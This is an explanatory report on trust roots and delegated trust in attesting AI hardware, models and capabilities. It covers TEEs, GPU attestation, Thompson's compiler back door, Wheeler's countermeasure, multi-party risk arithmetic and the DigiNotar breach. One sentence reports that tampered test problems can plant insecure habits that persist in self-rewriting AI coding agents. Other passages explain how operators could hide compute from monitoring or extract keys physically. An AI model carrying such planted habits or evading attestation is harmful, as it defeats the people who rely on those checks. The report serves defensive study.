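# Trust roots and delegated trust in attesting AI hardware and capabilities

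## How attestation works and whom it relies on

An attestation is a signed statement about the hardware an AI system runs on, the software or model it loaded, or the model's capabilities. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use attestation in AI services to show customers that the companies cannot read their data. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, asks whether regulators and treaty inspectors could use the same equipment to learn which models a data centre runs.

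The relying party is whoever acts on an attestation, and it almost never inspects the machine itself. It accepts a signature from an attesting party, such as a chip vendor or model evaluator, or relies on someone who vouches for that party's key. This delegated trust always ends at a trust root, which is a key, device or organisation that the relying party accepts without further proof. If whoever controls the root is dishonest or careless, every later check can pass when it should fail. Whether delegation reduces the risk of corruption or only moves it to whoever controls the root depends on how the checks are combined.

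### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a very common one, produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or all the weights of a large model. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated hash. No published method finds two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and a brute-force search would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Two people who each hold a copy of a file can therefore compare 64 hexadecimal characters instead of the full files. The hash identifies the file but doesn't measure its quality.

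A digital signature uses two keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that the signer publishes. To sign a document, software hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. What the document says may still be false, and a thief who copies the private key can also produce valid signatures.

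The person checking also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a name to a public key. On the web, organisations called certificate authorities (CAs) sign certificates for websites, and a browser that opens a site goes through these steps:

1. The site's server sends its certificate, together with the certificate of the intermediate CA that signed it.
2. The browser checks the name and the expiry date, then verifies the signature with the intermediate CA's public key.
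3. It verifies the intermediate CA's certificate with the public key of a root CA. The root CA signed its own certificate, which proves nothing. The browser accepts it because a copy already sits in the browser's store.
4. The browser may also check whether the CA has revoked the certificate, for example after a theft of the site's key.
5. The server signs fresh data from this connection, which shows that it holds the private key that matches the certificate.

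The root programme is the team at the browser or operating-system maker that decides which roots go into the store. Most people who rely on the padlock have never heard of it or of the CA.

### The roles in RFC 9334

Machine attestation follows the same pattern but involves more parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, set out a common vocabulary for it in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The document divides the work by who produces which message. Its "Attester" is the machine that the statement is about, which this report calls the attested system.

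| Message | Who produces it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The attested system | Hashes of its software, version numbers and settings, usually with a signature |
| Endorsement | The endorser, typically the manufacturer | A signed statement that the device can measure and sign reliably, for instance a certificate for its key |
| Reference values | Typically the manufacturer; for other software, its builder | The hashes that approved components should have |
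| Attestation result | The verifier | A pass or fail, or a longer list of findings about the system |

The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and endorsements under a policy that the verifier's owner sets. The relying party then applies its own policy to the result. Anyone who can tamper with the policies or the reference values can get a bad machine accepted without touching the machine. The attested system can obtain the result once and show it to many relying parties, like a passport, or each relying party can forward the evidence to a verifier it has chosen, as in a background check. Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trust, which is a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system. Attestation supplies evidence of trustworthiness, but the relying party must still decide whether to trust the system, as well as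 the endorser and the verifier.

### Measured boot and the quote

A computer starts in stages. Code in read-only memory runs first and loads the firmware, which prepares the memory and the attached devices. The firmware loads the bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and only then do applications start. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control. That hash is a measurement, and it goes into a register that software can extend but cannot overwrite. On many machines the registers sit in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that also holds signing keys. Extending a register follows one rule, where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings:

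new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

If the register starts at zero and the firmware, bootloader and kernel have measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, it ends at H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃). The final value depends on every component and on their order. If an intruder replaces the bootloader, the firmware records the replacement's hash before running it, and the replacement cannot undo that entry. The intruder would have to break the hash function to reach the expected final value.

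Secure boot, a separate safeguard that often runs alongside attestation, prevents a machine from starting code that lacks a valid signature. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that this leaves a gap, because properly signed firmware can still have vulnerabilities, the vendor may have since revoked it, and someone with access to the host can change security settings. The machine therefore also needs to report what actually started.

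No earlier stage measures the code in read-only memory, so the verifier accepts it because the manufacturer endorses it. The whole record depends on that code and on the signing key in the same hardware. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM does not collect measurements itself. Another component has to supply the values, and the relying party depends on that component too.

To report its state, the hardware signs the register values with an attestation key, producing a quote. Bursell, the head of an industry consortium for this technology, describes a quote in the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* as in effect a certificate, a signed piece of information that in this case is a hash. A quote from before an intrusion would still carry a valid signature, so the verifier first sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the hardware signs it along with the registers. A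 matching nonce proves that the signing happened after the verifier chose the number, but not that the measurements are recent, since a server last booted in March will still sign its March measurements in June.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran this sequence on a software emulation of a TPM. One register held a stand-in hash for the model file, and the signed data also included the hash of an AI agent's recorded output. The checking program accepted the correct quote and flagged one with a changed model hash. It also rejected an old quote under a new nonce and a forged output presented with a genuine quote. An emulator has no protected hardware, so the test supports the protocol's logic but does not show how well real chips guard their keys.

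*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the relying party, or a verifier acting on its behalf: that the signature leads back through a chain of certificates to the chip manufacturer, that the measurement matches a trusted reference, and that the nonce is fresh. The chain resembles a website's, except that a browser accepts many root CAs, any of which can ordinarily vouch for any site, while an Intel processor's chain must lead to Intel's root.

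*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of keys behind a quote from Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a feature of its server processors. A small Intel program on the server generates the attestation key and signs the quote with it. Another Intel program certifies the attestation key, using a key that it derives from the individual processor. Intel has issued a certificate for that processor's key. The verifier follows this chain up to Intel's root and should check whether Intel has revoked anything in it.

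### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Measured boot records which software started, but the machine's owner can still read its memory afterwards. In a cloud, the operator runs a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, which can ordinarily read whatever customers' virtual machines hold in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the operator, commonly by encrypting them before they leave the chip. It can also produce quotes about what it contains.

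Intel's older SGX protects a single program, which developers had to write for the purpose. Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, called a confidential virtual machine, so ordinary software runs in it unchanged. A TDX quote covers the memory contents at launch and has registers for what the virtual machine loads later, while AMD's version measures only the launch, according to Rezabek and colleagues. None of these designs guarantees availability, so the operator can still switch the machine off.

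Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory outside the CPU's protection. A GPU alone is not a complete TEE, according to Intel (2026): it needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU to establish trust in it and to manage the data that flows to it. NVIDIA publishes no full specification of how its H100 GPU does this, so Gu and colleagues pieced the procedure together from the open-source driver, patents and experiments:

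1. The driver in the confidential virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on encryption keys. Sensitive data then crosses the untrusted connection between CPU and GPU in encrypted form.
2. A verifier inside the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates, from the one for the GPU's attestation key up to NVIDIA's root. It substitutes its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain.
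3. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records and the identity of its driver and firmware.
4. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the report.
5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

NVIDIA protects data inside the GPU's package with access controls rather than encryption, because its designers consider it impractical to open the package and probe it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that traffic between GPUs is also unencrypted on eight-GPU servers of the H100's generation, but that the newer Blackwell generation encrypts it.

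Intel's verification service can combine the CPU and GPU attestations. It checks the CPU's quote itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verification service, and returns one signed token with both results, for up to eight GPUs. Intel can also use a local copy of NVIDIA's verifier, but that copy still gets its reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. So NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies its key, publishes the reference values and often compares the evidence against them. RFC 9334 permits one organisation to hold several roles. When one does, a customer who sees a chain of valid signatures is relying on the same company for all of them.

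### Isolation, software and custody

The phrase "attested server" can stand for three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

*Isolated execution* means that a genuine processor is running the workload in its protected mode, with current security updates. Software can meet this condition and still disclose all the data it handles. Gloria Z gives the example of an AI agent that runs in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud but sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude model for answers. The isolation works as designed, but the prompts carry the user's data outside the protected environment.

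Measurements support the claim about *loaded software*. This claim can hold without isolation, since an ordinary server with a TPM can prove which kernel it booted even while the operator reads its memory. The claim also doesn't guarantee how the software will behave. An intruder who takes over the kernel after launch leaves the launch measurement unchanged. Settings outside the measurement can also alter what the software does, and the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized gaps of this kind in its audit of WhatsApp's design.

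A quote from one virtual machine also does not rule out a second one running something else on the same hardware. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, is 10¹⁷ operations a second. An operator who hid that much could reach 10²⁴ operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 10⁷ seconds, or under four months.

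*Custody* means physical control of the machine. In slides on TDX, Intel (2024) lists what a confidential virtual machine proves to a relying party: that the expected image booted, that later measurements are as expected, that the platform supports TDX, and that it is fully up to date. The list does not include where the machine is or who has physical access to it. Yet Intel and AMD exclude active hardware tampering from the attacks their TEEs are meant to withstand, and researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys with cheap equipment. If an operator keeps a genuine, correctly measured machine where nothing prevents such an attack, the quote will not reveal this.

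Rezabek and colleagues would fill the gap with what is in effect a custody endorsement, a signed statement of who physically controls and protects a machine. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its data centres, and a protocol ties the TPM's quote and the TDX quote to the same physical machine. They assume that a provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own customers. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a similar signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. Both schemes rely on an organisation to vouch for facts that no processor can measure, but ownership differs from custody because an owner can leave a machine in someone else's building.

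### Configuration and capability

Everything so far concerns configuration attestation, which identifies the hardware, software or model that is running. Verifiers do this mainly by comparing hashes, and two competent verifiers with the same evidence, policy and reference values will reach the same answer.

A capability attestation states what a model can or cannot do, based on tests. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model could not complete a set of hacking tasks. That result depends on how people chose the tasks, how much effort they put into drawing out the model's best performance, and how they graded the attempts. Another evaluator with better prompts might get a different result, so failing to find an ability does not show that the model lacks it. Bicakci, who proposes attestation for AI systems that help score grant applications, states that it can show that the approved model and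 scoring rubric processed the unaltered application, but not whether the score was fair. Some prototypes run a model's tests inside a TEE and sign the results, which protects the record of the tests, but people must still interpret them.

A tiny change to one weight gives a model an entirely new hash but may barely affect its abilities. Connecting the model to new tools or removing a filter can let it do much more without changing the hash of its weights. A matching hash is therefore a poor guide to capability unless it covers everything that mattered in the tests. The evaluator's report describes only the copy that the evaluator tested, and connecting it to the copy that answers a customer's questions requires a configuration attestation.

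### A worked example

A hospital wants to run an open-weight model on a rented cloud server with a TDX processor and an NVIDIA H100. An outside evaluator has tested the model for medical errors and published a favourable report that identifies the weights by their hash. The hospital wants proof that the model processing its patient records will be the one the evaluator tested.

A software builder has prepared an image for the confidential virtual machine. It contains a kernel, the program that runs the model, a small boot program and a configuration file with the expected hash of the weights. The builder publishes the source code and the measurement that the image should produce. When the server starts, the boot program checks the GPU's attestation, hashes the weights, and stops if either check fails. Then the hospital's software takes over:

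1. It sends the server a nonce.
2. The processor returns a quote that covers the measurements, the nonce and the hash of a public key that the virtual machine has just generated for encrypted connections.
3. The verifier follows the certificates to Intel's root, checks that the processor's security version is current, and compares the measurements with the builder's published values.
4. The hospital's software opens an encrypted connection with the public key from the quote. Without that link, the operator could pass on a genuine quote from one machine and direct the records to another.
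5. The hospital sends the records.

Every check passes. The hospital has inspected none of the hardware and probably none of the code. It has relied on at least these parties:

| Party | What the hospital takes on its word | A failure that the checks would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip vendors (Intel and NVIDIA) | Only genuine chips hold certified keys, and the isolation works | Someone with access to a vendor's signing key certifies a false attestation key |
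| Cloud operator | Nobody tampers with the machine physically | A technician attaches a probe to the memory connection and extracts keys |
| Software builder | The image comes from the published source code, and the measurement covers every setting that matters | An unmeasured option copies the records elsewhere |
| Model developer | The published hash belongs to the model of that name | The developer publishes the hash of a different version |
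| Verifier | It performs every check against current reference values | It passes firmware with a known hole |
| Evaluator | The tests were sound and the report is honest | The model makes errors that the tests did not cover |

All of them must be careful as well as honest. A well-meaning builder can forget to measure a setting. Gloria Z warns that a builder who hashes a model's weights carelessly can end up with two quite different models that share a hash, even though nobody has broken the hash function.

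The hospital can remove some of these dependencies more easily than others. It can run the verifier itself and pay for a second evaluation. It can also insist on a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source code gets an identical file and can expose a builder who lies, although Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is not yet the norm. Provided that the TEE's isolation holds, the hospital no longer has to trust the operator's administrators, but it still has to trust anyone with physical access to the machine.

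The chip vendor is harder to replace. Anyone who can certify a hardware key can in principle produce valid reports for any measurement without possessing the chip, and the hospital cannot tell such a report from a real one. Sokolov concludes that hardware attestation shifts trust to the vendor and the verifier but does not remove the need for it. Christer and Rezabek, in *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild*, warn that relying on a vendor for updates and security patches can create a single point of failure, but they assume for the rest of their analysis that the manufacturer "can be fully trusted".

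## Does delegation move risk or reduce it? The arguments and the arithmetic

At the end of the worked example, the hospital had a set of passed checks but still had to trust seven organisations. A sceptic can argue that the checks gained it nothing, because some person or machine performs every check, and the hospital often knows no more about the checker than about the server. If it pays an inspector to examine how Intel handles its keys, it then depends on the inspector. Gloria Z raises this problem for AI treaties, where an auditor might get access to a vendor's manufacturing, but that "only transfers the trust requirement to the auditor". A second auditor who checked the first would also have to be trusted.

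Attestation could even leave the hospital worse off. A careful customer does not fully trust a cloud operator's unsupported promise that it runs the right model. If a false claim carries a valid signature, however, it looks proven, and the customer may drop the site visits and spot checks that would have exposed it.

### Thompson's compiler

The best-known statement of this worry is Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which explains how to hide a back door so that nobody can find it by reading the source code.

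A compiler translates source code, which programmers can read, into a binary, the machine code that a computer runs and hardly anyone reads. The C compiler on Unix was itself a C program, so each new version had to pass through an older copy. Thompson exploited that loop:

1. He altered the compiler to recognise the source code of the Unix login program. Whenever it compiled that program, it added a second password that only he knew.
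2. He made the compiler recognise its own source code as well. Whenever it compiled a new copy of itself, it inserted both alterations.
3. He compiled this version once, installed it as the official compiler, and deleted both alterations from the source.

From then on, every compiler built from the clean source was corrupt. The lecture also has an innocent example of the same effect. The compiler's source can define the symbol `\v`, a vertical tab, as `\v`. This works because somebody once wrote the character's number, 11, into the source of an earlier version, and each binary has since compiled that number into the next.

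Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He said he could have picked another tool that handles programs, and that bugs are harder to detect at lower levels. He thought a well-made bug in microcode, the instructions inside the processor, would be almost impossible to find. Hardware attestation starts at about that level, with code that no earlier stage measures.

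Thompson tried the attack on colleagues at Bell Labs, and accounts of the outcome conflict. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler 2010, first published in 2005) reports that nobody ever detected the attack. According to *Trusting Trust*, an online page of notes, a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and accidentally removed the back door while fixing the growth.

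Programs other than compilers can also be weak points. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that altered one utility among the roughly twenty ready-made programs from which the Linux distribution NixOS builds itself. That utility neither reads nor writes source code, but the alteration survived rebuilding from clean source and reached almost every program in a complete graphical installer. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) reports that AI coding agents that rewrite themselves can pick up an insecure habit from tampered test problems and often keep it in later versions.

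### Wheeler's second compiler

Thompson's attack works because the victim has only one line of compilers. Henry Spencer suggested in a short mailing-list post in 1998 that testers bring in an unrelated one. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, turned the idea into a tested method with a formal proof. Call the suspect binary A, its published source code S, and the unrelated compiler T. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be the result of the compiler compiling itself, and the tester proceeds like this:

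1. Compile S with A. The output should match A exactly. A corrupt compiler can pass this test too, but a mismatch usually means that the tester has not reproduced the original build conditions.
2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. Its machine code differs from A's because T translates differently, but it should behave the same way because it comes from the same source.
3. Compile S with B to get C.
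4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A faithfully implements S, A and B are the same program in different machine code. Both give the same output for the same input, so C must equal A. If A contains a back door that S lacks, C also lacks it, so A and C differ. The tester never runs A in steps 2 and 3, so A cannot interfere.

The proof needs several assumptions. T must not contain the same hidden alteration as A, although it may be slow, or even malicious in ways that do not affect this job. It must give the language features used in S the meaning that S relies on. The compiler must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. The tester also needs a trustworthy machine, a trustworthy comparison program and genuine copies of A and S. Even then, a match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source to find any back door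 there.

Wheeler's first trial, on a small C compiler called tcc, produced a mismatch that wasn't caused by an attack. The compiler mishandled some 8-bit numbers, and it stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12-byte slots without setting the last two bytes. Once Wheeler worked around both faults, the files matched.

The dissertation added a trial of Wheeler's method on two small Lisp compilers that another researcher had written, one correct and one with a back door like Thompson's. Each could reproduce itself perfectly. The method cleared the correct one and flagged the other, and the differing lines pointed to code that looked for a login program.

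The largest trial covered the C compiler in GCC, the usual compiler on Linux, with Intel's compiler as T. The files matched, but only after a long search turned up a library that GCC's build process had copied instead of recompiling. Wheeler also had to build that copy of GCC for the trial, because the Fedora project had not kept enough information to recreate the one it shipped. So the method scales to a large compiler and can catch a known back door in a small one, but none of the trials found an unknown attack in software that people were using.

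Wheeler argues that replacing compiler A with a trusted compiler T would have "merely moved the trusting trust attack to a different location", since everyone would then have to protect T perfectly. He objects to having a central agency build everyone's compilers for the same reason. When T is used to check A, an attacker has to corrupt both in matching ways, usually without knowing which compiler the tester will choose. The tester can also repeat the check with more compilers, including a private one. A second party can therefore lower the risk if the relying party requires it to agree with the first, but replacing the first party with the second only moves the risk.

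The hospital could ask for a check like this on the tools that built its software image, but checking the processor would be much harder. Wheeler thinks the method could work on chips in principle, but a tester would need a way to decide that two chips are equal, and small defects make even untampered copies differ. Manufacturers also often keep the final layout secret, even from the people who designed the chip. Finally, a passing result for one chip would prove nothing about other chips from the same production line.

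### When one new party helps

A relying party, such as a hospital, often has no second compiler to check against and must decide whether to accept one new attesting party. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a cloud operator would lie about which model it runs, and a 1% chance that the attesting party would back the lie. If the two are independent, the chance that the hospital receives a false but attested claim is 10% × 1%, or 0.1%. Some risk remains, but it is a hundred times smaller than the original 10%. If the operator owns the attesting party or can pressure it, however, the 1% rises towards 100%, and the hospital's risk returns towards 10%.

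Delegation should therefore shift trust to a party with less reason to cheat. Sokolov compares hardware attestation to an aircraft's flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The airline controls neither step, so it cannot secretly change the record in its favor. An evaluator who depends on a model's developer for the next contract is less independent than that investigator.

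The new party should also be harder to corrupt. A company that keeps its signing key in protected hardware and requires two employees to approve each use is harder to compromise than a single administrator with a password.

A party that weighs the odds will cheat if G > q × L, where G is its gain from cheating, q the chance of discovery and L its loss if discovered. If it stands to gain $1 million and lose $50 million, its expected loss exceeds its gain once the chance of discovery is above 2%. Wheeler's method raises q because outsiders can apply it after release, and anyone who doubts their result can ask another tester. But an attacker could put malicious code into one release of a compiler's source and remove it from the next, so Wheeler recommends testing every release, or at least testing at unpredictable times.

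The risk of exposure is a weak deterrent when a government can compel secrecy. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who argues that no cloud company would order its staff to steal from customers because one whistleblower could destroy the business. The Ritual engineer replies that a US national security letter, a demand for records, forbids the recipient to tell the customer about it. The US government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. A provider that complies with one loses nothing unless the order leaks.

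Finally, the relying party has to be able to replace a party that fails. Suppose a party has a 1% chance of becoming corrupt each year. If customers always notice and replace it within a month, the chance that it is corrupt on any given day is about 1% × 1/12, or 0.08%. If nobody can remove it, the chance that it becomes corrupt within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. To replace Intel, the hospital would have to move to other processors.

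Delegation can also add risk, because a party that many people rely on is worth more to corrupt. Wheeler expects attackers to concentrate on widely used compilers, since a popular compiler gives them far more victims and each extra compiler they tamper with raises the risk of discovery. Suppose it costs an attacker $2 million to corrupt a verifier, including the risk of punishment, and each client is worth $20,000 to the attacker. The attack loses money if the verifier has fewer than 100 clients, but brings in $100 million if it has 5,000. The verifier's chance of failure therefore rises as more people trust it, even if its staff and security stay the same. A larger clientele may also notice more, which would lower the risk, but scrutiny may not grow as fast as the attacker's potential gain.

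### Any, all, or k of n

Let p be the probability that a party fails in a given year by signing a false statement, whether through dishonesty, carelessness or theft of its key. The values of p below are illustrative, and we assume for now that parties fail independently.

Suppose first that any one of n parties can vouch for anything. The relying party is safe only if all n stay sound, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

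risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100 authorities and p = 0.1%, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5% a year. Web browsers are in roughly this position. Halving every authority's risk would cut the total to 4.9%, and removing 90 of the 100 would cut it to 1%.

The same formula applies to a chain in which each party vouches for something different and one failure is enough to cause harm. If each of the hospital's seven organisations had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%. A second verifier that had to agree with the first would cut the risk at that link from 1% to 0.01%, but the total risk would only fall to 5.9%, because the other six links would each still have a 1% chance of failing.

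Now suppose that all n parties must sign the same statement. A false one gets through only if every party fails:

risk = pⁿ

For three parties at 1% each, that is 0.01³, or one in a million.

Between these two lies the k-of-n scheme, in which at least k of the n parties must agree. An attacker then needs k or more failures. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i parties out of n, and add up the cases:

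risk = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

Under a 2-of-3 rule with p = 1%, exactly two parties fail with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297, and all three fail with probability 0.000001. The total is 0.000298, or about 0.03%, which is roughly 300 times the risk under the all-of-three rule.

The stricter rule also makes true statements easier to block. If n − k + 1 parties withhold their signatures, fewer than k remain and the statement cannot pass. The table assumes that each party has a 1% chance of signing something false and, separately, a 1% chance of being unwilling or unable to sign something true.

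| Rule | Parties needed to pass a false statement | Risk | Parties needed to block a true statement | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3% | 3 | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.03% | 2 | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0.0001% | 1 | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.001% | 3 | 0.001% |

With three parties, any rule change that makes forgery harder also makes blocking easier. Going from 2 of 3 to 3 of 5 makes both harder, but the relying party has to find two more parties as good and as independent as the first three. Blocking may also be more likely than forgery in practice, since an outage, a bankruptcy or a dispute over fees can cause it. If each party is unavailable 5% of the time, a 3-of-3 rule fails to produce a signature 14% of the time, and a 2-of-3 rule fails 0.7% of the time.

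### When failures come together

The one-in-a-million figure depends almost entirely on the safeguards failing independently. Even a small chance of a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once, is enough to invalidate the calculation.

Keep three parties with a 1% risk each, but let a tenth of that risk come from a cause that they share. With probability 0.1% the shared cause strikes and all three fail together. Otherwise each fails on its own with probability of about 0.9%. If β is the shared fraction, then

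risk ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ = 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.1%

The risk has risen a thousandfold, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. That term does not contain n, so ten parties with the same shared weakness would still leave a risk of 0.1%. To keep the risk for three parties to two in a million, the shared part could be no more than one ten-thousandth of each party's risk, which nobody could realistically demonstrate for three companies in the same industry.

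Common causes also change which rule is best. With the same tenth of the risk shared, the 2-of-3 rule has a risk of about 0.12%. Unanimity is 300 times safer against forgery than the 2-of-3 rule when the parties are independent, but only slightly safer with this shared risk, and it still lets a single party block everything.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. Wheeler discusses an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different developers write programs to the same specification, then ran the programs on a million test inputs. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely than chance to fail on it too, perhaps because developers make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a specification. Wheeler argues that this barely weakens the two-compiler test, since a back door that copies itself will not arise twice by accident. The finding is more worrying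 for capability attestations, because three evaluators who use the same public test questions and prompting tricks could all miss the same ability.

Reproducible builds can also have this problem. If ten volunteers all start from the same corrupted tools, as in the attack by Malka and colleagues, they will get identical files with the same back door. Wheeler's remedy is deliberate variety, using compilers from unrelated organisations, compilers older than the one under test, and different processors and operating systems.

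A government can be a common cause of failure too. The engineer at Ritual points out that secret orders to a cloud operator and a chip vendor would together defeat a TEE, since the operator can capture encrypted data and the vendor may hold the keys. The engineer admits that the vendor keeping such keys is speculative. But if both companies answer to the same government, a customer should not multiply their risks as though they were independent.

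A determined attacker produces a similar effect even when the parties share no weakness. Someone who needs three signatures and has one will focus on the other two, perhaps using the same trick. If the chance of failure is 1% for the first party, 20% for the second once the first has failed, and 50% for the third after that, the chance that all three fail is again 0.1%.

### Integrity and secrecy

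All these formulas concern integrity, meaning that nobody passes off a false statement or result as true. Sharing data with more parties to protect integrity makes a leak more likely. Suppose a hospital sends each patient record to three cloud operators and compares their answers. If at least one operator is honest, a false answer from the others will stand out, so all three must collude to fool the hospital. If each has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the risk is one in a million. But any one of the three can leak the records, so the risk of a leak is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, which is about three times the risk with a single operator.

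Spreading the operators across countries helps integrity, because no single government can then force them all to lie. It does not keep the records confidential, because a government that can compel one operator can get everything that operator holds.

Comparing answers also requires that honest operators give the same one. Wheeler had to make his compilers deterministic for this reason, and that is harder to do with AI models. Sokolov notes that models often choose their words partly at random, and that even with the randomness fixed, parallel processors can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The hospital would have to fix the random settings and the exact numerical software on all three servers, or accept answers that are only close, which could let a dishonest operator make small changes undetected.

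If a chip vendor keeps copies of its root signing key at three sites so that a fire cannot destroy it, a thief has three places to steal it from. The vendor can instead split the key so that any two of the three sites can use it together, but one site's share reveals nothing about it. If each site has a 1% chance of being breached, the risk of theft is then about 0.03%, as under the 2-of-3 rule, and the vendor loses the key only if two sites fail.

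Patient records are harder to split, because a model has to compute on them. Secure multi-party computation lets several operators calculate a result together while each sees only a share of the data that is meaningless on its own. Adding operators then improves secrecy as well as integrity. However, the engineer at Ritual warns that the method slows responses, handles fewer requests and sends much more traffic between the operators, which causes the most trouble when they are far apart.

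## How web certificate authorities have failed

The 9.5% yearly risk in the last section is based on the assumption that each of 100 certificate authorities has a 0.1% chance of failing each year. The public record of real failures on the web, which is somewhat detailed from 2011 on, shows how authorities fail and who discovers the failures.

A false certificate mostly helps someone who already controls part of the victim's connection, such as an internet provider or a government that can give it orders. They can use it for a man-in-the-middle attack. When the victim opens their email, the attacker's server answers in place of the real one and presents the false certificate. The certificate passes the browser's checks, so the browser shows the padlock. The attacker can then read the password and pass the traffic on to the real site, so the victim notices nothing.

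### A break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch company founded by notaries in 1998, sold certificates for websites, Dutch government services, and electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. In 2011 an intruder took over its systems, and the company hired the security firm Fox-IT to investigate.

According to *Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the intruder reached DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and by 1 July had worked through the office network to the segment that held the CA servers. The intruder first tried to make a false certificate on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July.

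DigiNotar's CA servers stood in a physically well-protected room, but both staff and the intruder could manage them over the network. Prins (2011) found in the interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, that one weak administrator password gave access to all of them. The public web servers ran outdated software, and none of the servers Fox-IT examined had antivirus protection.

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but does not let anyone copy the keys out. The intruder did not need to copy them, because software under the intruder's control on the CA server could request signatures from the module once an employee had activated a key with a smartcard. DigiNotar could not say when most of its keys had been active. Some servers had been signing revocation lists automatically, which suggests that staff had left keys activated.

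DigiNotar found 128 false certificates in a routine check on 19 July and revoked them. It found 129 more the next day, 75 more by 27 July and another, for Google's domains, on 29 July. By then it also had evidence that computers in Iran were checking the status of false certificates. At the end of July the company believed it had contained the intrusion, and it did not warn the public or the browser makers.

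DigiNotar had revoked 333 fraudulent certificates, but Fox-IT later counted at least 531. One that DigiNotar missed was valid for every address ending in google.com. The intruder had made it on 10 July, and it did not appear in DigiNotar's records. From 4 August, somebody used it on a large scale against people in Iran. An Iranian user then saw a warning in the Chrome browser and posted about it on a Google forum. Chrome showed the warning because DigiNotar was not on its short built-in list of authorities that could vouch for Google's own sites. The news became public on 29 August, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening.

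Other browsers had only the ordinary checks, one of which relied on DigiNotar itself. A browser could send a certificate's serial number to the CA's status server to check whether the CA had revoked it. DigiNotar's server followed the standard of the time and returned "good" for any number not recorded as revoked, including those DigiNotar had no record of issuing. On 1 September, Fox-IT had the server changed to return "revoked" for all unknown numbers.

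The status requests did at least let the investigators estimate the number of victims. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 internet addresses that had asked about the false Google certificate, 95% of them in Iran. Most of a sample of the rest were proxies and similar relays, which Iranians may well have been using to get around censorship. The count is only a rough guide to the number of people, because several people can share an address and some older browsers sent no status requests.

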